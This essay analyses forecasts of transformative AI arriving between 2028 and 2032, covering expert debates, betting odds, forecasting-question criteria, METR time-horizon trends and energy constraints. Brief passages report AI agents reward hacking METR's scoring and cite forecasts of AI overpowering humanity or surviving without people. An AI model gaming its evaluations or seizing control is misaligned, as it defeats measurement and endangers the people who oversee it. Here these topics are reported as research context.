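# Two-to-six-year timelines to transformative AI, and when to bet for or against them

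## What a two-to-six-year timeline claims

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect it in two to six years, which from December 2026 means between December 2028 and December 2032 ("the window"). Others who have studied the question just as long expect it to take decades, and people on both sides have offered to bet on it.

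A forecast of transformative AI can be about when AI becomes capable of transforming society or about when it actually does so, and the two may be years apart. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review of forecasts, counts AI as transformative once it has the capability, and notes that a system still in a lab has not yet changed anything.

Transformative AI, like the industrial revolution, would not arrive on a day anyone could name, so forecasters who want a date use a narrower milestone as a stand-in. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model shaped much of the later debate, used the date at which somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that transformative AI might come before or after that date, but that the proxy was concrete enough to have a median. Other forecasters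 ask when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The choice of stand-in can change the answer a lot. In three surveys, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, but the median answers differed by more than 60 years in each survey, according to Convergence Analysis. Short forecasts are also sensitive to the definition. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026 that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

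### The terms

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. When someone says "four years", they usually mean the median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. According to Convergence Analysis, Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. People would have shortened this to "2040", although it left a 40% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2050 or never.

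A four-year median from December 2026 falls in December 2030, the middle of the window, but a forecaster can hold that median without being sure that transformative AI will arrive within the window. Suppose she gives it a 10% chance of arriving by December 2028, 50% by December 2030 and 65% by December 2032. She then puts 55% on the window itself and 35% on the possibility that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of it. If a two-to-six-year timeline is read as a claim about medians, its weakest version is that transformative AI has at least an even chance of arriving by December 2032.

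**Training compute and scaling laws.** Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs, and a common one is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss (how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the rest are constants. Loss falls smoothly as N and D grow. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a balanced run with a hundred times the compute trains a model about ten times larger on ten times the data. The formula doesn't give the loss at which a model could do somebody's job, and much of the argument over timelines is about that number.

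**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, where greater efficiency means reaching the same capability with less computation. If a developer uses ten times the compute of a base-year model, and newer algorithms need a quarter as much for the same result, effective compute has risen by a factor of 40. The AI Futures Project notes that this figure depends on which measure of capability is used to define "the same result." The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute can determine what a model can do.

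**The time horizon.** METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, calls this the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model still failed half the tasks of that length, so it could not do everything a programmer does in five hours. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is also unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

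At odds of 3:1 against an event, someone who bets on it risks $1 to win $3. If the event has probability p, she expects to make 3p − (1 − p) dollars, which is zero when p is 25%. In general, odds of k:1 against correspond to a probability of 1/(k + 1), so 10:1 against is about 9%. A party's break-even odds are the odds at which it expects neither gain nor loss. In a bet on timelines, the short side expects the milestone soon, and the long side expects it later or never.

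### Four, thirteen and forty years

Informed people can differ enormously about timelines. The best-known example is *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written debate published in late 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI. He asked them in what year AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Later, each debater also gave a probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across the board) by 2027.

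| | Median for 99% of remote jobs | Approximate date | Chance of AGI by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | 50% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | 20% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | 6% |

Kokotajlo and Cotra started with the same kind of model, which estimates how much effective compute the milestone needs and then when somebody will have it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute needed was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower. He had come to put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he thought a model could learn mostly from very short tasks, with a little training on long ones. He guessed that it would need 100 trillion short data points and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. He also expected AI engineers to speed up research inside the labs well before the rest of the economy got much use out of them.

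Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated delays in the past. But he argued that the planning fallacy affects forecasts people make by imagining a series of steps, not extrapolations of trends like Moore's law, which people don't slow by half to allow for it. He could picture the milestone in 2025, so he doubled the wait and forecast 2027.

Cotra agreed with much of this but disagreed about the degree. Labs could still scale up quickly by spending more, and she gave a 25% chance that the remote-jobs milestone would arrive within the three or four years before training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, getting more compute would require more chip factories and data centres, which would slow progress. She also noted that the models of the day were poor at picking up a new skill from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs, and that useful products had arrived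 about two years later than she had pictured. None of this looked fatal to her, but nearly every surprise would lengthen a four-year timeline.

She remarked that the gap between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% was a single bit of evidence, which made it hard to argue about. The gap is actually about 1.6 bits, because moving from 3:1 against to even odds takes evidence three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Two people's timelines can therefore look years apart even though one modest observation would close the gap.

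Erdil disagreed more fundamentally, giving only a 50% chance that the compute-based picture had captured most of what mattered. He said that if it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer waits. This alone explains his late median, because half the weight on Cotra's distribution gives only a 25% chance by her median date, and the other half adds little that early. He gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years.

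In the meantime, he expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in five to ten years. He thought AI would be valuable but would not transform the economy, because it would still have odd gaps in its competence (he had heard that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe). He thought even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, perhaps ten, to have their full effect, because businesses would be slow to use them.

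All three have since changed their estimates. Erdil had guessed that individual AI labs might earn $30 billion a year within ten years. At the start of 2025, a commenter on Habryka and colleagues calculated that OpenAI would reach that revenue in about three years on existing trends. Erdil replied that the revenue point had influenced him, and he cut his median to 30 years. By that April, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put it at about 20 years, or around 2045. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for a larger event, annual US economic growth above 5%, as 2055 to 2060.

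Cotra moved further. In the same 2025 comments, she attributed this mainly to AI agents improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks of a few hours. In 2026 she described her January forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative. She now writes on Planned Obsolescence that AI research could reach "parity" in roughly four years. At parity, taking away the AIs would slow the work more than taking away all the people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (January 2026) proposed a more demanding milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and grow without humans, and called it plausible within five to ten years.

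Kokotajlo's forecast has changed least. He now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August 2026 update moved it only slightly earlier. That date is not directly comparable to the 2027 he gave in the debate, because an automated coder is narrower than an AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, and because the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

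The three forecasters have moved closer together, and Erdil, the most sceptical of them, has halved his estimate of the time remaining. This is some evidence for shorter timelines, but it is weaker than it looks because the three read the same benchmarks and respond to each other's arguments, and because their latest forecasts are for different events.

### Why people bet on it

At the end of the debate, Kokotajlo outlined a six-stage path to superintelligence, and the others said how much reaching each stage would change their forecasts. At stage four, when millions of people treat an AI as a co-worker, Kokotajlo would put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 90%, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%. Erdil warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to tell whether they had happened. A couple of years later, Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage four, and Erdil could no longer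 remember what he had taken stage four to mean.

A bet makes that harder to do. Before money changes hands, both parties have to write down an event, a date and a way of deciding, and the loser pays for having been wrong. It also leaves a record that neither can quietly reinterpret. (Kokotajlo and Erdil later went looking for such a bet between themselves.)

Given the probabilities in the table, Kokotajlo and Erdil could both have expected to profit from a bet. Suppose they had agreed on a definition of AGI and bet on its arrival by 2027 at 3:1 against. Kokotajlo, at 50%, would have risked $100 to win $300 and expected to gain $100 on average. Erdil, at 6%, would have risked $300 to win $100 and expected to gain $76. Any odds implying a probability between 6% and 50% would have looked good to both, if each valued the money the same whether or not AGI arrived by 2027.

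I think the counter-view, that an offer to bet is not an argument, is largely right. When pressed to justify a median around 2065, Erdil said he was essentially expressing the betting odds he would accept on intuition. Someone could have taken those odds without learning why he held them. Declining a bet also doesn't show that a person is insincere. They may dislike gambling, doubt that the other side will pay, or expect money to be of little use if they win. And a rich or publicity-minded person can offer generous terms on a belief they hardly hold.

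One settled bet is also weak evidence about who reasons better. Erdil put the chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027 at 94%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that result was about 1.9 times as likely on Erdil's estimate, which should change an onlooker's view only a little. If it does arrive, that result was about 8 times as likely on Kokotajlo's. An accepted bet also gives less information than a stated probability. Someone who backs an event at 3:1 against has shown, at most, that they put its chance above 25%.

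## Choosing the event and working out what it implies

Anyone who wants odds on a short timeline has to name the event first. Forecasters usually mean one of these, listed roughly in the order they could happen.

| Event | What has happened | What can delay it after the event above |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can take over the coding at an AI company | |
| Remote work automatable | AI could do 99% of today's remote jobs | Most remote jobs need skills that coding doesn't |
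| Remote work automated | Employers have handed those jobs to AI | Contracts, regulation, habit, customers who want a person |
| All occupations automated | Machines do the physical jobs too | Somebody has to build the robots, in large numbers |
| World output growing several times faster | Output doubles every few years, where it now takes more than twenty | Mines, factories and power plants take years to build |
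| Human extinction | Nobody is left | AIs that outlived us would have to run all of that alone |

Work can be automatable, meaning that AI is able to do it, before it is actually automated. Habryka and colleagues asked only when AI would be able to replace remote workers. A firm that could replace its accountants still has to rewrite its procedures and satisfy its auditors, and it may wait until a competitor does the work more cheaply. So someone could be right that AI can do all remote work in 2030 and still lose a bet that employers will have handed it over by 2032.

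On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the raw capability. Unlike hospitals or courts, AI companies are lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and they can take over a slow supplier's work.

AI could cause human extinction before it automates nearly all physical work. Answering a reader of the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would become able to overpower humanity soon after it could do remote work, and before it could do nearly all physical work. He reasoned that overpowering people probably takes original research but not sophisticated robots. He thought AI might gain all these abilities within a year, or even a month, but that actually automating the physical jobs would take longer.

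Killing everyone is harder if the AIs have to survive afterwards. Cotra's "self-sufficient" AI population would have to maintain its own power supply, mine quartz for silicon and make its own chips, with robots doing the physical work. By her definition, AIs that could do all this aren't self-sufficient while people still run the power plants. She also thinks AIs could take over the world while still depending on people for some physical jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Cotra calls self-sufficiency nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI at Understanding AI, believes it might never happen.

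### What the forecasting questions ask

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, has two widely quoted questions about general AI. One is about "weakly general AI", and an early version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to pass four tests that a typical college graduate could pass. The other is about the "first general AI system", and its standard is harder to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that second question on a play-money betting site, gives the criteria in full. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition based on jobs.

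| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" | Expert panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work | A chat test, pronoun puzzles, SAT maths, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | A two-hour chat test with adversarial judges, exam questions in many subjects, interview-level coding | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
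| Physical work | None | Assembling a model Ferrari | None |
| Cost | No limit | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | A demonstration or a credible claim by the developer, with a vote of three people if anyone disputes it | A demonstration, a credible claim by the developer, or a vote of three people | More than half the panel |

The criteria can also change while people are forecasting. The older wording of the "first general AI system" question required at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, includes only the average requirement.

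In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, career advisers at 80,000 Hours think this harder question is both too strict and too lax. Robots lag behind other AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date well past the point at which AI does remote jobs. But the criteria don't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so a model could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote work.

A more basic objection is that a system could meet the criteria without being generally intelligent. The questions require a "unified" system, to rule out a bundle of separate programs. But a developer could train an existing language model further on SAT maths, pronoun puzzles and the video game. The resulting network would count as unified because it could do all three, but it might be no better at anything else. Defenders reply that the tests are so different that any single system that passed them all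 would have to be fairly general. That is plausible if nobody trains for the tests, but the rules allow a good deal of such training, apart from a limit of ten SAT exams in the training data.

The harder question is less exposed to this problem because judges can ask whatever they like in a two-hour conversation, but one successful demonstration is still enough to resolve it. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put 76% on the criteria being too weak, though the market has so few traders that the number means little.

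The vagueness could help either side of a bet. A commenter on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (2025) noted that the weaker question might resolve because of a system that isn't AGI, which favours people betting on short timelines. The commenter added that it might never resolve because people can't agree what it means, which favours those betting on long ones. The SAT limit could cause such a disagreement, since AI companies seldom publish what they train on.

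The panel's definition is much closer to what most people mean by AI that can do office work. But a bet on it would depend on a majority of panellists agreeing that AGI exists, and they could agree late. A footnote to the same report describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

Another of the panel's questions offered slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it. Forecasters who expected less would have had no scenario to choose, so the answers can't show how many of them there were.

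### What should be visible, year by year

Suppose somebody expects AI to be able to do nearly all remote work by the end of 2030, and to have transformed the economy by the end of 2032. The table uses arithmetic to show what progress toward those dates could look like, and isn't a forecast.

The task lengths start from METR's longest measured time horizon at 80% success, which was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The jobs and growth columns are calculated backwards from a scenario in which, by the end of 2032, half of all workers have been displaced and output is doubling in under two years. The electricity column starts from an assumed 3% of current US consumption.

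| End of | Task length, doubling every 6 months | Task length, doubling every 12 months | Workers displaced by AI | World growth per year | AI's electricity, as a share of current US use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 hours | 5 hours | 0.8% | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 28 hours | 9 hours | 1.6% | 3% | 6% |
| 2028 | 3 weeks | 19 hours | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| 2029 | 11 weeks | 1 week | 6% | 6% | 24% |
| 2030 | 11 months | 2 weeks | 13% | 12% | 48% |
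| 2031 | 3.6 years | 4 weeks | 25% | 24% | 96% |
| 2032 | 14 years | 7 weeks | 50% | 48% | 192% |

(The weeks, months and years are working time.)

The length of tasks AI can complete is the most useful early sign. If it doubles only once a year, AI at the end of 2030 will still fail one in five tasks that take an expert two weeks. Companies could divide long projects into shorter tasks, but it is hard to see how such a system could replace nearly everyone who works remotely. The task lengths projected at the two speeds already differ by a factor of three at the end of 2027.

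Recent evidence favours short timelines. When the Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public all expected it to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3.1 takes less than one and a half doublings, so a forecast that allows more than four years for it now looks far too slow unless progress nearly stops.

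But a horizon on software tasks does not measure office work. People who expect fast progress have also overshot before. One reviewer of work by Habryka and colleagues judged that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but that progress had still been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

**AI's share of AI research** should also rise early if the short timeline depends on AI speeding up its own development. Cotra expects AI companies to use AI that can speed up their research within a couple of years of having it, so if a company's researchers could still do without AI in 2029, that would be evidence against transformation by 2032. Companies' own estimates of this share are weaker evidence than measured output, because people can disagree about what counts as AI doing a piece of research.

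**Employment** is much less informative at this stage. On the path in the table, AI has displaced fewer than one worker in a hundred by the end of 2026, and some of those people have found other jobs, so both sides should expect an ordinary national unemployment rate now. Employers can stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone, so the effects should appear first among young people in exposed jobs such as coding and customer support. Weak hiring there is still ambiguous evidence, because employers also cut junior posts when interest rates rise or after hiring too many people. Those explanations will be much less plausible by the end of 2030, when AI would have displaced about one worker in eight on this path.

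**Adoption and productivity** are easy to confuse. An AI company's revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but even firms that use it widely can gain little from it. An early study of customer-support workers using an AI assistant, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found the largest gains among the least skilled. The most skilled handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved slightly fewer problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. The assistant was far from able to replace the best workers, though the study is weak evidence about what a much later model could do.

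If the window is right, firms should already be giving AI whole tasks in at least a few kinds of work, above all software. Higher productivity across the economy can come later, and faster growth later still. In the table, growth stays at its usual 3% through 2028, and then the growth rate doubles every year. A bet on world growth in 2028 would therefore be of little use, because people who accept the window and people who reject it would predict nearly the same number.

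**Electricity** use should rise early, because companies have to build data centres before they can run the models. Epoch AI puts AI at a few percent of US electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12%, but estimates that data centres' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months. The largest training runs may draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

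This growth can't continue for long on the existing grid. If AI's electricity use doubles every year from 3% of today's US consumption, it will equal nearly half of that consumption in 2030 and nearly all of it in 2031. Anyone expecting transformation at the end of the window has to assume much more power generation, much more efficient computing, or slower growth in compute.

Efficiency could greatly change estimates of AI's energy demand. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) added an AI computing sector to a model of energy, the economy and the climate, and found that electricity demand did not rise in proportion to AI services. Such estimates also rest on shaky assumptions. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post, first assumed that a day's AI labour would take 140 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models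 process) at $5 per million, or $700. After seeing data on real use, its author changed this to about 10 million tokens at $1 per million, or $10, and the energy bottleneck looked much less immediate.

Slow growth in electricity use could mean that AI is stalling or that it needs less electricity to run. Cancelled data centres, together with no growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, would be much clearer evidence against transformative AI arriving in two to six years.

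### Could energy use grow a thousandfold?

Habryka and colleagues also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo forecast that this would happen about four years after AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Habryka and colleagues give Erdil's median as 2177. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, and that one could tell a compelling story either way. Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion seems is a poor guide to whether it is true, compared with building models and debating them.

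One reader put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%, and listed how long energy use had taken to double in the past.

| Period | World energy use at the end (TWh a year) | Years for it to roughly double |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1890 | 10,684 | 90 |
| 1890–1940 | 22,869 | 50 |
| 1940–1960 | 41,814 | 20 |
| 1960–1978 | 85,869 | 18 |
| 1978–2018 | 172,514 | 40 |

A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take 180 years at the fastest historical pace. Even Erdil's date therefore requires energy use to grow a little faster than it ever has, for a century and a half. A thousandfold increase in 20 years means doubling every two years, and in four years it means doubling every five months. The reader added that known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about 250 years at today's rate of use, but three months at a thousand times that rate. Solar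 power could in principle supply the energy, but only by capturing about 12% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Others replied that the historical rates describe an economy run by people, and that a million superintelligent AIs directing a country's industry might design one that grows much faster. Fast physical growth is possible in living things, since a population of fruit flies can double its total mass every two days. The sceptics' best answer was that AI would at first depend on people for physical work. Today's factories have to make the first robots, and people would have to build the tools and plants that make the next ones. One sceptic argued that the Manhattan Project would probably still have needed four years to build a bomb even if it had started with complete blueprints.

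The historical record is a weak limit on growth once machines can make more machines without human labour. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who expect AGI late, reject an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but still expect an economy that doubles every year or two. Ten such doublings would take 10 to 20 years, and energy use would take longer to grow as much if each dollar of output needed less energy. Growth that large within four years looks much harder to defend, because the first doublings depend on factories and power plants that people build at the usual speed.

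We can judge the two-to-six-year window without settling any of this. If energy use started doubling every year in December 2030, it would be only four times its starting level by December 2032. The absence of a thousandfold increase by then would not indicate whether AI could do remote work, or even whether it had begun to transform the economy.

### Making plans

The whole distribution of possible arrival dates matters more for planning than its median does. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

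Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree and nobody can be confident of seeing things more clearly than the rest. Even Kokotajlo's forecasts are broad. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he gives a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

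Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting until the date is more certain, since by then it may be too late to do much. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against AI arriving early, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the governments and the technology itself may all be different, and plans based on the current ones would lose much of their value.

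His example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By this reasoning, founding a research field or doing a PhD can still be worthwhile.

The discount is much larger for someone who expects transformative AI in two to six years. The forecaster in the earlier example has a median of December 2030. If work is worthless once transformative AI arrives, then on that forecast a project that pays off after two years keeps 90% of its value, one that takes four years keeps 50%, and one that takes six keeps 35%. A six-year project therefore has to be about 2.6 times as good as a two-year one to match it. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so some long projects would still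 be worth choosing. He also notes that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person adds more now, which favours quick projects.

She should therefore start with research that has to be done before transformative AI arrives, and choose long training only if it is much better than the alternative or useful from the first year. A doctorate that produces safety research along the way is a safer choice than one that is valuable only for the job it leads to. The same distribution is also a reason to keep saving, because it gives her a 35% chance of reaching 2033 without transformative AI. She would then still have rent to pay and a retirement to fund, and could not get back the years in which she saved nothing.

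## Putting a probability on the window

One way to estimate the probability that transformative AI arrives within the window is to extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that would matter. Another is to collect other forecasters' predictions and correct for their known biases. Both methods require a lot of judgement, and their results differ enough that both are worth using.

### How METR fits a time horizon

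METR's time horizon, the trend most people extend, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first pays people to do the tasks. Most of these people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times.

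An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂H − log₂t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

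Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. A curve through those two points implies that the model would succeed on 36% of 32-hour tasks and 12% of tasks that take a month of working time. These percentages are averages, and success can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

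METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. The estimated doubling time depends on the date the line starts from. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, according to the AI Futures Project.

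### Extending the line

The time needed to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ start). A work-month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a work-year (2,000 hours) is 7.0. From 3.1 hours, they are 5.8 and 9.3 doublings away. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates.

| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-year at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 80% |
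|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | July 2029 | August 2031 |

Every date in the table falls before the window closes in December 2032, and most fall before it opens. The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the choice between 50% and 80%. At the three doubling times, the 50% horizon should be about 120, 70 and 37 hours at the start of December 2026, so anyone with a newer measurement can check which row is closest.

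It is hard to argue that growth will stay at the fastest row's rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). Developers could increase that kind of training quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so the post forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. It still cites the trend in support of a median of three years to AGI. If computing power also grew more slowly, the trend would slow further.

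### How far to trust the measurements

METR has few tasks that the best models still fail, so its latest estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it had at the time. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

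The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift every date in the table by about five months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

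Agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs and has several people review them before it settles the scores. But people can disagree about what counts as cheating, and because there are so few long tasks, counting a handful of disputed runs as passes rather than failures can change the horizon a lot.

Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth up to early 2025 look less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since, because the best models had already passed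 30 minutes by then.

The largest doubt is whether results on tidy tasks carry over to messier work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. He goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since software is itself valuable work and AI companies do a great deal of it. But METR agrees with much of his premise. It describes its human completion times as those of a new hire with no background in the project, and it found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

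*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, partly fills the gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

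Data from inside AI companies allow a better comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures, with each band placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend, though it starts from a much lower level. If the rate continued, the horizon would reach a work-month in the spring of 2029 and a work-year in late 2030, both inside the window.

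The same curve is much less encouraging about reliability, with the 80% horizon growing only from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Two points are weak evidence, and 16 minutes is much shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported on. But Naam came to a similar view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is widening. A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, an 80% work-year horizon on real work would come at the end of 2030 with four-month doublings, and in the summer of 2034 with seven-month doublings.

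Nobody knows which horizon would be enough, either. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. At his doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. His colleagues also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, but people disagree strongly about how much faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list this disagreement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as a reason to look for other methods. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

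### The report from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most important new evidence of the year. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

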